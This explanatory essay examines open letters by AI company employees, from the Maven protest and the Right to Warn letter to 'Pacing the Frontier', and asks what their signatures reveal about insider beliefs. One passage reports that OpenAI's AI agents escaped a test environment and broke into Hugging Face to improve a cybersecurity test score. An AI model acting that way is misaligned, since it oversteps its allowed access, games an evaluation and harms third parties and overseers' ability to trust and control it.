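# AI lab employees' open letters on AI risk and what their signatures reveal

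## How employee letters began and how they differ from letters anyone can sign

Employees of AI companies have signed public letters about their employers' work since 2018, when thousands of Google staff objected to a Pentagon contract. Some later letters were about AI as a whole. In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". In July 2026, more than 1,300 people signed "Pacing the Frontier", a letter about the speed of AI development.

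Many of the signers work at frontier labs, companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta that train the most capable AI models. Outsiders cannot inspect most of what goes on there, so a signed warning from the staff looks like valuable evidence. How much outsiders can learn from it about what experts believe depends largely on who could sign and how the organisers checked the names.

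### Three kinds of letter

Public letters on AI differ in whom the organisers admit:

- An open-signup letter is one that anyone may sign, usually through a web form.
- An invited letter is one whose organisers approach chosen experts, or check that signers meet some standard.
- An insider letter is one that only current or former employees of the companies concerned may sign.

The pause letter of March 2023 was first open to signers by invitation and later to anyone. Staff of the Future of Life Institute, a US non-profit, wrote it in consultation with AI researchers including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. According to the institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023), the other signers learned of it only when the institute asked them to sign. The letter, the institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then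 OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Labs and outside experts were to use the time to write shared safety protocols, and governments were to impose a moratorium if the labs did not pause quickly.

Anyone could then add a name through the web form, and false ones appeared almost at once. Gorrell's *"Ja Rule" "Signed" The AI Open Letter Today* found OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman, Bill Gates and the rapper Ja Rule on the list. Altman's name reappeared after the institute had removed it and tightened its checks. The Asia Business Daily's *'Letter Urging AI Development Halt with Musk Participation'... Controversy over 'Fake Signatures'* reported that pranksters also entered the names of China's president, Xi Jinping, and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, who publicly disowned the letter. The institute attributed the false names to an early leak on social media. It stopped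 displaying new names while its checkers caught up, and said it had directly verified the names near the top of the list.

The list had more than 1,100 names when Kahn (2023) reported on it at launch, and it has since grown to 31,810. The Future of Life Institute now puts every published signature through an email check, filters for spam and duplicates, and a review by a member of its vetting team. It marks a signature as verified only if it has been in direct contact with the signer or can point to a public declaration. These precautions are reasonable, but an email check shows only that someone controls an address, not that the person is a professor or chief executive. Within days of the launch, the institute was counting more than 1,500 professors and 1,800 chief executives among the signers.

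Two months later the Center for AI Safety, another US non-profit, published its Statement on AI Risk, an invited letter one sentence long. Its signers held that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority", on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. It contained no proposal, so people who disagreed about a pause could all sign it. Supporters could also sign through a form, but they had to confirm a work email address, and the organisers published only names that met a standard they had set. This delayed publication, and some supporters complained about the wait.

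The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) listed Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic among the signers. CIO Dive counted more than 300 signers at launch. Time noted that the people at the top of AI companies had not signed the pause letter, and that nobody from Meta had signed the new statement. The three lab chiefs signed alongside philosophers, climate scientists and a former president of Estonia, so the statement was not an insider letter.

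"We Will Not Be Divided", from February 2026, is an insider letter in the strict sense because its signers were employees of Google and OpenAI. The organisers promised to verify signatures but let signers keep their names from the public, according to Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits*. Verifying a letter of this kind means confirming where the signers work, regardless of how eminent they are.

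Restricting a letter to employees also lets outsiders work out the signing rate, because they can look up the company's headcount and divide the number of signers by the number of people who could have signed. Nobody knows how many people looked at the pause letter's form without signing, and only the organisers of an invited letter know how many experts declined.

### Project Maven and its aftermath

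In September 2017 Google took on an 18-month contract for Project Maven, a US Defense Department programme that used AI to analyse drone video. Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, later described the work as "low-res object identification". In their letter, which Global News' *Google employees ask tech giant to pull out of Pentagon AI project* printed in full, the employees who objected called it a surveillance engine that would detect vehicles and other objects, track their movements and pass the results to the military.

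The letter, addressed to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, became public in April 2018. It opened with the statement that Google "should not be in the business of war". Its signers asked Google to cancel the project immediately, and to adopt and enforce a policy that neither it nor its contractors "will ever build warfare technology".

Most of the letter answers defences the signers had already heard. Greene had assured staff that the technology would not fly drones or launch weapons. The signers replied that once the military had the software, it could easily use it to help with both. They answered the point that Microsoft and Amazon were also taking part by saying that Google's history and its reach into billions of lives set it apart. They also appealed to Google's self-interest, arguing that the contract would damage its brand and make it harder to hire.

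About 3,100 people had signed when The New York Times reported on the letter in April. By the start of June, more than 4,000 had signed and at least a dozen employees had resigned, according to Fortune's *Google Won’t Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018). Alphabet, Google's parent company, told investors it had 85,050 employees at the end of March, so about 3.6% of its workforce had signed in April and about 4.7% by June. Excluding Alphabet's other subsidiaries would make both percentages slightly higher.

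Even so, Google partly gave way. On 1 June Greene told cloud staff that the company would let the contract lapse in March 2019 and would not seek another. The signers had asked for immediate cancellation, but a week later Greene (2018), in *Incorporating Google's AI Principles into Google Cloud*, made clear that Google would not cancel early, because it "honors its contracts".

Google granted the employees a narrower version of their second request. In the AI principles it published the same day, it promised not to design or deploy AI for weapons "whose principal purpose or implementation" is to injure people, or for surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms. It also said it would keep working with the military on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, and search and rescue, some of which a ban on "warfare technology" might have excluded.

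The promise lasted until February 2025, when Google removed the passages on weapons and surveillance. The Jersey Evening Post (2025) reported that Google replaced them with a commitment to "appropriate human oversight, due diligence, and feedback mechanisms" in line with international law and human rights. Hassabis and James Manyika, a senior vice president, explained in a blog post that the technology had changed quickly since 2018. Google had already been rebuilding its defence business for some time. In December 2022 it won a share of a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $9 billion, compared with a few million for the Maven contract.

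### The letters of 2026

The subject came back in February 2026 through a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. Anthropic would not let the Pentagon use its models without limits on domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. While the two sides were still arguing, Google and OpenAI staff published "We Will Not Be Divided", which asked their leaders to "put aside their differences and stand together" in refusing the same terms.

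The signers also explained why they made their letter public. They wrote that the Pentagon was trying to divide the companies by making each fear that the other would give in, a strategy that "only works if none of us know where the others stand". By that reasoning, each added signature was useful because it gave staff at the rival company some reassurance.

Axios counted more than 160 signers from Google and more than 40 from OpenAI on the first evening. The totals later reached about 800 at Google and 100 at OpenAI, according to The Next Web's *Google’s AI researchers told management to refuse classified military work*. Alphabet had nearly 200,000 employees and OpenAI fewer than 10,000, so the signing rate was about 0.4% at Google and at least 1% at OpenAI. The Decoder reported that more than 100 Google AI employees wrote separately to the company's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, asking for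 the same limits.

The companies did not stand together. The US government labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" and ordered its departments to stop using the company's products. Within hours, OpenAI signed a deal with the Pentagon. OpenAI announced its own limits on surveillance and weapons, but staff objected to the deal, customers boycotted the company, and at least one senior employee resigned. Altman later apologised for a "sloppy and opportunistic" agreement and said OpenAI would renegotiate parts of it.

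In April, Google was negotiating to put its Gemini models on the Pentagon's classified networks. On 27 April, more than 560 employees sent Pichai a letter asking him to refuse all classified work, according to The Irish Times' *Google staff urge chief executive to block US military AI use* (2026). DeepMind staff coordinated the letter. Two-fifths of the signers worked in Google's AI division and a similar share in its cloud unit. AFP's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026) put the total above 600, including more than 20 directors and vice presidents. About a third of the signers withheld their names.

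Their argument was more technical than the one in the Maven letter. Classified networks have no connection to the public internet, so Google cannot see what users ask its models there or what they do with the answers. The company had proposed contract language against mass surveillance and against autonomous weapons without human control. The employees thought this language was unenforceable because Pentagon policy forbids outsiders to impose controls on the Pentagon's AI systems. They reasoned that if Google could not observe a breach, it could avoid complicity only by keeping its models off classified networks.

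Google confirmed the deal the next day. It allows "any lawful government purpose" and includes a sentence that the system "should not be used for" mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without appropriate oversight. The Next Web's *Google signed the Pentagon’s classified AI deal* describes that sentence as advisory. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research group LawAI, read the terms as requiring Google to remove technical safeguards that block lawful uses. In February, before the April letter, Google had dropped out of a Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled drone swarms, reportedly after an internal ethics review.

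*Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) reports, citing a DeepMind researcher, that the letter had around a thousand signatures by early May. That is roughly 0.5% of Alphabet's workforce, about a ninth of the Maven rate. A signing rate depends on how many people heard of the letter and felt safe signing it, as well as on how many agreed, so the lower rate does not by itself show that Google's staff had become more willing to accept military work. The same researcher said that some colleagues did not know the letter existed, because management had never clearly announced the contract. A former employee who had resigned over Maven told Nolan that Google had since closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network, and that layoffs had weakened the staff's bargaining position.

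### Views about use and views about danger

The Google letters are about who should use AI and for what, not how dangerous the technology is in itself. A pacifist who considers AI a modest technology could have signed the Maven letter. Someone who fears that AI may cause human extinction could have refused because they believe democracies need capable armed forces.

Concern about AI risk and opposition to military work do not always go together. Hassabis and Manyika both signed the Statement on AI Risk in 2023, and both put their names to the 2025 post that defended dropping the weapons pledge. The DeepMind researcher who spoke to Nolan opposed the classified deal but said that present language models are too slow and too large to run inside a drone. The researcher worried about the precedent for later systems. It would therefore be a mistake to count the Maven signers among experts who fear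 advanced AI.

### Four premises

Other insider letters do address the danger. The case for giving them special weight, as a guide to what experts believe, needs four premises:

1. The signers are who they say they are.
2. They know things that outsiders do not.
3. Signing costs them something, so they would not do it unless they meant it.
4. They resemble the colleagues who did not sign.

The people behind the April letter appealed to something like the last three: knowledge, personal risk and resemblance to colleagues. SiliconANGLE's *Hundreds of Google employees sign letter* (2026) quotes the signers' statement that "our proximity to this technology" gave them a responsibility to speak. Those who stayed anonymous feared retaliation. One organiser told the Financial Times of an "almost total consensus" in DeepMind against the programme, which is a claim about everyone who had not signed.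 Settling whether these three hold up would take a long argument, but the signers' identity is easier to test.

For signers who give their names, the premise is fairly safe. Someone falsely listed in public is likely to deny signing, as LeCun did within days, and hundreds of colleagues can notice if they don't recognise a supposed employee's name. About two-thirds of the signers of the April letter, nearly 400 people, gave names that could be checked in these ways.

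The other third did not, so readers have to trust the organisers about them. The February organisers said they were unaffiliated with any AI company, so they had to confirm employment from the outside. The April organisers were Google staff, who could more easily recognise colleagues but, as campaigners, had an interest in a large total. Neither Axios nor The Next Web reported any false names. The later figure of a thousand is less reliable because it comes from a single unnamed employee.

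A verified employee is also not necessarily an expert. If two-fifths of the 560 April signers worked in the AI division, that is about 225 people. The rest worked at Google too, but some may have known no more about frontier models than a well-read outsider.

The premise that signers are who they claim to be mostly holds for insider letters. This gives them a clear advantage over the pause letter in its first days, but much less of one over the Statement on AI Risk, whose organisers also checked work addresses and published the names. If an insider's signature deserves more weight than an invited professor's, the reason must be what the insider knows, what they stand to lose by signing, or how well the signers represent their colleagues.

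## What the Right to Warn letter shows about inside knowledge and the cost of signing

The 13 people who signed *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* on 4 June 2024 based their case on what insiders know and what they risk by speaking. They wrote that AI companies hold "substantial non-public information" about what their systems can do, how well their safeguards work and how large the risks of different harms are. They said the companies had weak obligations to share some of this with governments and none to share it with civil society. The signers did not trust all of them to share it voluntarily, because effective oversight would cost the companies money.

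The Right to Warn letter listed risks ranging from deeper inequality and misinformation to a loss of control over autonomous AI systems, which it said could end in human extinction. The signers argued that until governments oversee the companies, current and former employees are among the few people who can hold them to account. But confidentiality agreements stopped employees from raising concerns with anyone except the company itself. Ordinary whistleblower law did not help much, because it focuses on illegal activity and many of the risks the signers worried about were not yet regulated.

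They asked AI companies to commit to four things:

1. Not to make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism of the company over risk, and not to punish such criticism by withholding "any vested economic benefit", such as shares an employee has already earned.
2. To provide a verifiably anonymous way for current and former employees to raise concerns with the board, with regulators and with an independent expert organisation.
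3. To support a culture of open criticism, in which employees may also take their concerns to the public as long as they protect trade secrets.
4. Not to retaliate against employees who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

The signers accepted that employees should try an adequate anonymous channel before going public, once a company had one.

### The 13 signers

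Eleven of the thirteen signers were current or former employees of OpenAI, and the other two were current or former employees of Google DeepMind. Seven signed by name. Jacob Hilton, Daniel Kokotajlo, William Saunders, Carroll Wainwright and Daniel Ziegler had left OpenAI, Ramana Kumar had left DeepMind, and Neel Nanda still worked at DeepMind. The six anonymous signers were four current and two former OpenAI employees.

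None of the current OpenAI employees who signed gave their names, so Nanda was the only current employee of either company who did. Kokotajlo told The New York Times, in a story the NZ Herald reprinted, that the current OpenAI staff feared retaliation. Three outside scientists endorsed the letter: Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Geoffrey Hinton, a Turing Award winner who used to work at Google.

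OpenAI had about 770 employees in November 2023. Unless it had shrunk by the time of the letter, the four current employees who signed were at most about 0.5% of its staff. As with the Google letters, this share does not measure how many colleagues agreed, and the organisers have said little about whom they approached.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

A non-disparagement agreement is a contract in which an employee promises not to criticise the company, often after leaving. Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* quotes the Vox reporter Kelsey Piper, who had seen the agreement OpenAI gave departing staff. It barred them from criticising the company for life and from acknowledging that the agreement existed. Those who refused to sign risked losing their vested equity, which for many was worth millions of dollars.

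Kokotajlo, who forecast AI progress in OpenAI's governance division, resigned in April 2024 and refused to sign. He valued his equity at about $1.7 million. AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers, describes what happened next in its case study *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*. On 11 May he wrote on the forum LessWrong that the equity was about 85% of his family's net worth. Vox published its investigation on 17 May, and OpenAI contacted him within three hours.

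Altman said the next day that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. He apologised for the clause and said he had not known about it. Days later, Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent* reported on leaked documents suggesting that he and other executives had signed papers with such terms.

On 23 May OpenAI wrote to former employees that it "has not canceled, and will not cancel, any vested units", according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). It also promised to drop non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and released former staff from their existing obligations unless these were mutual, an exception Quartz noted. AIWI cites an estimate that more than 500 people may have signed the agreements, but only five have said publicly that OpenAI released them.

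When the letter appeared in June, OpenAI's spokesperson Lindsey Held said the company was proud of its safety record and agreed that "rigorous debate is crucial". She pointed to an anonymous hotline opened in April and a new safety committee. She did not answer the four requests in her statement. Google did not comment.

### What companies and lawmakers have granted since

Companies have gone furthest on non-disparagement. OpenAI had made its main concession before the letter came out, and Anthropic began removing similar terms from its severance agreements on 1 June 2024. According to AIWI, the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index scored companies in January 2026 on whether such agreements can block safety warnings. Anthropic got 10 out of 10 for stating explicitly that they cannot. OpenAI and Google got 7, and Meta and xAI got zero because they had disclosed no such protection.

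California has turned part of the request for an anonymous channel into law. SB 53, which the governor signed in September 2025, applies to companies that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must let certain employees report dangers anonymously inside the company. They must update the employee monthly and share the reports with their directors quarterly, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025). The law does not require a channel to an independent expert organisation. In January 2026, LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* identified OpenAI as the only company publicly known to be large enough for these duties.

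SB 53 also narrows the gap in whistleblower law that the signers complained about. Employees can now report a "specific and substantial danger" to the public without showing that anyone broke the law, and companies may not use contracts to stop them. But the danger must come from a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion in damage. These protections cover only employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing" the risk of critical safety incidents, and LawAI points out that nobody yet knows whether this means a handful of safety staff or a large share of the company. Contractors have no protection, although a panel convened by the governor recommended including them, according to San Francisco Public Press' *California’s New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*. The state can fine a company at most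 $10,000 for retaliation, though an employee can also sue.

The signers' requests about speaking to the public have fared worst. SB 53 protects employees who report to the state attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company, but not those who go to a newspaper. OpenAI published a policy in October 2024 that bans retaliation against employees who raise concerns and affirms their right to report to government agencies, but AIWI doubts that its promises are legally binding. Article 87 of the EU's AI Act applies the EU whistleblower directive to reports of breaches of the Act. The directive protects some people who go public after official channels have failed, which is close to what the signers wanted, but it covers only breaches of the law.

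U.S. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would protect employees who report a substantial and specific danger, with no minimum number of deaths. They could take a warning to Congress, the Justice Department or their own boss, according to LegisLetter's *S. 1792*, which listed no action on the bill since its referral to committee when the page was last updated in June 2026. That month Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical rules as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, thought this gave the proposal its best chance of a vote. In October three House members introduced a broader bill to protect whistleblowers at companies under the Federal Trade Commission's jurisdiction, according to the Office of Rep. Jan Schakowsky's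 *Schakowsky, Trahan, Kean Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Protect FTC Whistleblowers* (2026).

### What the signers did not disclose

The signers said that companies were withholding important information, but they revealed none of it. They cited public statements by AI companies, governments and other experts for the risks. They gave no probability or date for a disaster and described no incident. The letter shows that they wanted a safe way to speak and thought extinction possible. Someone could have signed it whether they put the chance of catastrophe at 1% or 70%.

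Kokotajlo told The New York Times that his own figure was 70%. He also saw a 50% chance that artificial general intelligence, a system able to do anything a human can, would arrive by 2027. Nothing indicates that the other 12 shared these estimates, and it is hard to tell how far the estimates were based on inside knowledge. In a previous job he had expected such a system around 2050, and he moved the date forward after seeing how quickly AI was improving, which outsiders could see too. Some of the former employees had ties to effective altruism, a movement that has worried about existential threats from AI for years, so part of their concern may predate anything they learned at OpenAI.

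Kokotajlo made one specific allegation in the interview, that in 2022 Microsoft had tested a version of its Bing search engine in India without approval from a safety board it ran jointly with OpenAI. He said some OpenAI employees believed this version contained the unreleased GPT-4. Microsoft's spokesperson denied at the time that the tests had used any OpenAI model, and readers could not check either account.

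Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* found the charges thin but suggested that the signers' agreements might have forbidden them to say more. This is a good explanation, since Kokotajlo had written in May that he was still under the confidentiality obligations he accepted when he joined. His refusal to sign on leaving had kept him free to criticise OpenAI, but not to reveal its secrets. So the lack of detail does not show whether the signers knew something frightening or had nothing to tell. Employees with only a general unease about their company would have faced the same restrictions and could have written the same letter.

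Some signers said more later. Saunders testified to the US Senate in September 2024 that companies were racing ahead without knowing how to make advanced AI safe. Kokotajlo said that nearly half of the OpenAI staff who once worked on the long-term risks of AI had left (Nolan, 2025). These statements are useful for judging a company's priorities, but they reveal little about what its unreleased models could do.

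The exit agreements are the best-confirmed piece of inside knowledge. OpenAI appears to have used such terms since 2017, but the public did not know how restrictive they were until Kokotajlo spoke. Leaked documents and the company's reversal then confirmed his account. This is good evidence that insiders can know important things about how a lab treats its staff, but much weaker evidence that they know AI to be more dangerous than outsiders think.

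The signers' more general claim, that companies know things about safety that the public does not, still looks right. SB 53 now requires developers to publish some safety information and report serious incidents to the state, but it exempts those reports from California's public records law. Nolan (2026) concluded in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* that AI labs alone still decide what the public learns about their safety incidents.

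### How much a signature costs

A costly signal is an act that is evidence of a person's belief because it would be too expensive for someone who did not hold that belief. Kokotajlo's refusal to sign the papers in April 2024 fits this definition. If he thought there was an even chance that OpenAI would cancel his $1.7 million in equity, refusing had an expected cost of $850,000. An employee with only mild doubts about the company would have signed and kept the money.

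He kept the equity in the end, but this hardly weakens the signal, because what matters is what he expected when he decided. It is less clear which belief he was signalling. He explained on LessWrong that he wanted to keep his ability to criticise the company and was not yet sure what he would say. His willingness to give up the equity shows that he was sincere and cared a great deal about being free to speak, but it cannot show that his 70% estimate is correct.

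It is harder to judge how much the other signers risked. OpenAI had promised 12 days before the letter's release on 4 June that it would not take away vested equity. Former employees who signed had to trust that promise, and they still risked a legal dispute or damage to their careers, but the threat was much smaller than the one Kokotajlo had faced in April. The anonymous signers risked being identified. Nanda signed by name while still employed, which took some courage, although most of the group's public criticism was aimed at OpenAI rather than his own employer.

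A letter from November 2023 shows how little a signature can mean when signing is low-risk. OpenAI's board dismissed Altman on Friday 17 November. *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (The Irish Times, 2023) reports that by the end of Monday, 747 of the company's 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the remaining directors resigned and reinstated him. That is 97% of staff, about 20 times the signing rate of the Maven letter at Google.

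The signers who threatened to quit said that Microsoft had promised jobs to all of them, PYMNTS reported. Such a promise would have made quitting less risky. They also had money at stake in Altman's return. Thrive Capital and possibly other investors had offered to buy employees' shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, in a sale due to close at the start of December. Fortune (2023) called the deal "as good as dead" without him.

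Employees had reason to sign whether they admired Altman or only wanted to sell their shares. As more people signed, the pressure on the rest must have grown, because anyone who didn't sign would be one of a few dozen holdouts, and Altman might soon be their boss again. Even Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, who had voted on Friday to dismiss Altman, was by Monday calling for the board to resign.

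Some of the people who signed the Right to Warn letter anonymously had probably also signed the OpenAI staff letter seven months earlier, since 97% of the staff did. The 747 signatures on that earlier letter therefore don't show whether the signers thought OpenAI was developing AI safely.

### Current and former employees

Former employees can criticise a company at less risk than current ones, but their inside knowledge starts to go out of date once they leave. Four of the five current employees who signed the Right to Warn letter withheld their names, compared with two of the eight former employees. Ziegler, who signed openly, had left OpenAI in 2021, before it released ChatGPT, so nothing he saw as an employee there could have concerned the models of 2024.

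Current staff still have reasons to be careful. Sayidali and colleagues describe a safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said her objections had nothing to do with the dismissal, and Sayidali and colleagues note that almost nobody could prove otherwise. OpenAI's dismissal of three more safety researchers in October prompted similar fears, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026).

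In September 2024, about 120 current and former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed in support of SB 1047, a California bill that would have made developers of large models take precautions against critical harm and would have protected whistleblowers. Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024) quotes their view that the most powerful models "may soon pose severe risks", such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and wider access to biological weapons. Because this is a claim about AI itself, these signatures are better evidence than those on the Right to Warn letter of what signers believed about the danger, though "may soon" is consistent with a wide range of probabilities.

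Signing was harder for OpenAI's current staff than for Anthropic's, because OpenAI opposed the bill and its staff had to contradict the company in public. Anthropic had asked for changes and then concluded that the bill was probably beneficial on balance, as Saunders and Kokotajlo (2024) noted in a letter criticising OpenAI's position, so an Anthropic employee who signed was roughly in line with management. Combining the two groups in one total of 120 hides this difference. Nobody can calculate a proper signing rate either, because nobody publishes how many people have ever left the four companies. The governor vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024.

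The OpenAI insiders who signed an April 2025 letter about the company's restructuring had all left. Nine former employees joined Hinton, Russell and others, more than 30 people in all, in asking the attorneys general of California and Delaware to stop a plan that would end the non-profit parent's control of the business, according to Goldman (2025), in *Ex-OpenAI employees sign open letter to California AG*. Because outsiders signed too, this was not strictly an insider letter. Its main argument drew on OpenAI's certificate of incorporation and its leaders' past statements, which any outside lawyer could have read. The former employees could add first-hand testimony about the mission that had attracted them to the company, and twelve former employees had offered such testimony to a federal judge less than two weeks earlier.

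OpenAI responded that some of these former employees now worked at Anthropic, a competitor. The group answered that none of the nine did. The objection is generally fair, since someone who has moved to a rival loses little by criticising their old firm and may even please their new one. It applies more strongly to the Right to Warn letter, because two of its signers, Saunders and Ziegler, now work at Anthropic.

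The same few people also appear in several of the letters. Kokotajlo and Hilton signed both the Right to Warn letter and the restructuring letter, and Kokotajlo and Saunders wrote the letter criticising OpenAI over SB 1047. Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor, represented the Right to Warn group and later filed the former employees' request to the court. Treating each letter as a new group of worried insiders therefore counts some of them two or three times.

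## What more than 1,300 signatures on "Pacing the Frontier" do and do not show

On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of AI companies published a joint statement about the speed of AI development. Three of them, Neel Nanda, William Saunders and Daniel Ziegler, had also signed the Right to Warn letter, which was aimed mostly at OpenAI. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the new statement.

### What the signers asked for

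*Pacing the Frontier* (2026) is only a few sentences long. It is about automated AI research, also called recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the work of designing and training their successors. The signers reason in four steps:

1. The leading AI companies believe they could be close to automating AI research.
2. Nobody can predict how much this would speed up progress, but AI capabilities might grow faster than people can understand or control them.
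3. Society may therefore need "the option to buy time" to deal with new risks, improve security and strengthen oversight.
4. Competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone, and the world has no tools for slowing everyone down together.

"Pacing the Frontier" asks only that the US government support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Pacing means deliberately limiting how fast AI capabilities advance across all developers, which may or may not mean stopping.

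The signers did not ask anyone to slow down now, which was easy to miss in coverage such as ABC7 Los Angeles' *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026). *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signers, said they did not want a pause. The signers also did not say what the tools would be. Some experts told Nolan they had in mind something like nuclear arms control, with a way to verify that every company was slowing down.

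Much of what worried the signers was already public. On 4 June Anthropic called for a globally coordinated way to pause AI development and disclosed that its Claude models wrote more than 80% of its code. On 21 July OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to get a better score on a cybersecurity test. Someone with no inside knowledge could have reached the signers' conclusion by reading both announcements.

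### Who signed

akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier — signatories and comments*, a copy of the list posted on the code-sharing site GitHub on launch day, counted 867 named and 267 anonymous signers. Anthropic had 533, OpenAI 330, Google 191 and Meta 62. The other 18 worked elsewhere, at companies such as Thinking Machines, Microsoft and Mistral. Almost half of the list therefore came from Anthropic, which is much smaller than Google or Meta.

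Many of the signers were very senior. They included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and four of his co-founders, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, Jakub Pachocki and Shengjia Zhao. Google's signers included Anca Dragan, who leads its AI safety work, and Jasjeet Sekhon, Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer. Recruiters, account executives and a content producer also signed, and their jobs may give them little knowledge of how close AI research is to being automated.

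Sam Altman did not sign at launch, but the next day he told reporters that he had talked with White House officials about the need to slow AI development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). His case suggests that people who agree with a letter may still have reasons not to sign it.

The list kept growing after the launch. It had 1,273 verified names on 30 July, according to Le360's *More than 1,200 AI workers urge US government to "deliberately pace" development* (2026). Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026) put the total at 1,324 by 2 August and noted that Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, had signed.

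### How one text covers different beliefs

Seventy of the launch signers added a personal comment, and the comments show how differently people who signed the same text see the danger:

- Nate Kratzer, a data scientist at Meta, thought that "the most likely outcomes are good", but that the risk of a catastrophe was high enough to take seriously.
- Jeremy Hadfield, who works on the technical staff at Anthropic, did not believe the current pace was "yet dangerous". Hadfield thought automated research could make it dangerous over the next couple of years.
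- Leo Gao, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, saw "a deadly race towards an intelligence explosion" and wrote that humanity must coordinate a slowdown to survive.
- Elizabeth Edwards-Appell, an operations manager at Anthropic, wrote that nobody knows how to keep smarter-than-human AI under control. She called building it anyway "an insane and suicidal thing to do".

The signatories also disagreed about the remedy. Micah Carroll of OpenAI thought the world might urgently want an international slowdown or even an indefinite ban. Danny Sawyer of Google feared that pacing could do more harm than good, but signed because a planned attempt would be better than one improvised in a crisis. Dylan Moore of OpenAI wanted the United States to keep its lead.

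All of these people could sign because even a small chance of disaster can justify preparing for it. Someone who puts the chance at 2% can want the tools to exist, just as a homeowner can want a fire extinguisher without expecting a fire. A signature without a comment therefore suggests that the signer considers dangerous acceleration a real possibility, but not how likely they think it is. We can't infer the other thousand or so signers' estimates from the 70 comments, because people with strong views were probably more inclined to write one.

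A few comments contain first-hand information that the Right to Warn letter lacked. Nicholas Joseph leads pretraining at Anthropic, the stage that produces the base models behind Claude. He wrote that the models do more of this work every month, including designing and analysing experiments, and that this had "significantly increased our rate of progress". He did not know where the trend would end. His comment is good evidence that AI is speeding up AI research at Anthropic. It does not show whether faster research will lead to a loss of control. Joseph said only that rapid acceleration "might be dangerous for society".

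People who fear AI most also criticised the text's breadth. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that superintelligent AI could wipe out humanity, went through it clause by clause. He welcomed the passage on automated research but thought the rest was "softpedaling". He argued that experts disagree about whether AI has a 2–20% chance or a more than 90% chance of destroying civilisation, and that engineers who disagreed like this about a bridge would close it at once, not begin a joint statement by mentioning the better commutes it might bring.

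Soares also thought the phrase "emerging risks" was ambiguous. Readers would take it to mean incidents like the Hugging Face break-in, while many signers had human extinction in mind. He proposed writing that society may need the option to stop before automated AI research "accelerates out of control".

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replied to these points in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. He agreed that Soares's version was better on the merits, but thought many fewer people would have signed a letter that used the word "stop". He also thought the organisers had made the text deliberately ambiguous and found about the best available trade-off between how much a letter says and how many important people sign it.

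If Mowshowitz is right, so many people signed partly because the wording was mild. A blunter letter would have had fewer signers, but readers would have learned more from each signature.

### Company support and self-interest

Employees took little risk by signing a text that their employer supported. Anthropic's chief executive had signed, and the company had been calling for a way to pause AI since June. OpenAI said in its endorsement that AI might one day accelerate so much that the world "will need to pace the rate of AI advancement". Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the letter's wording.

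This means employees at both companies risked little by signing. Unlike the staff who had backed SB 1047, OpenAI's staff did not have to contradict their employer, and they could sign alongside the chief scientist. A signature is still evidence that the signer agrees with the letter, because most people don't sign statements they think are false, but it doesn't show whether the signer is deeply worried or mildly concerned.

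Signing was probably riskier for Meta's 62 signers than for their counterparts at Anthropic, although they had some protection because their chief scientist had signed too. On the day the letter came out, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, complained that rival labs' discourse was "overwhelmingly filled with doom", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* (2026). He also told The New York Times that tight control of AI would mean "abandoning our values".

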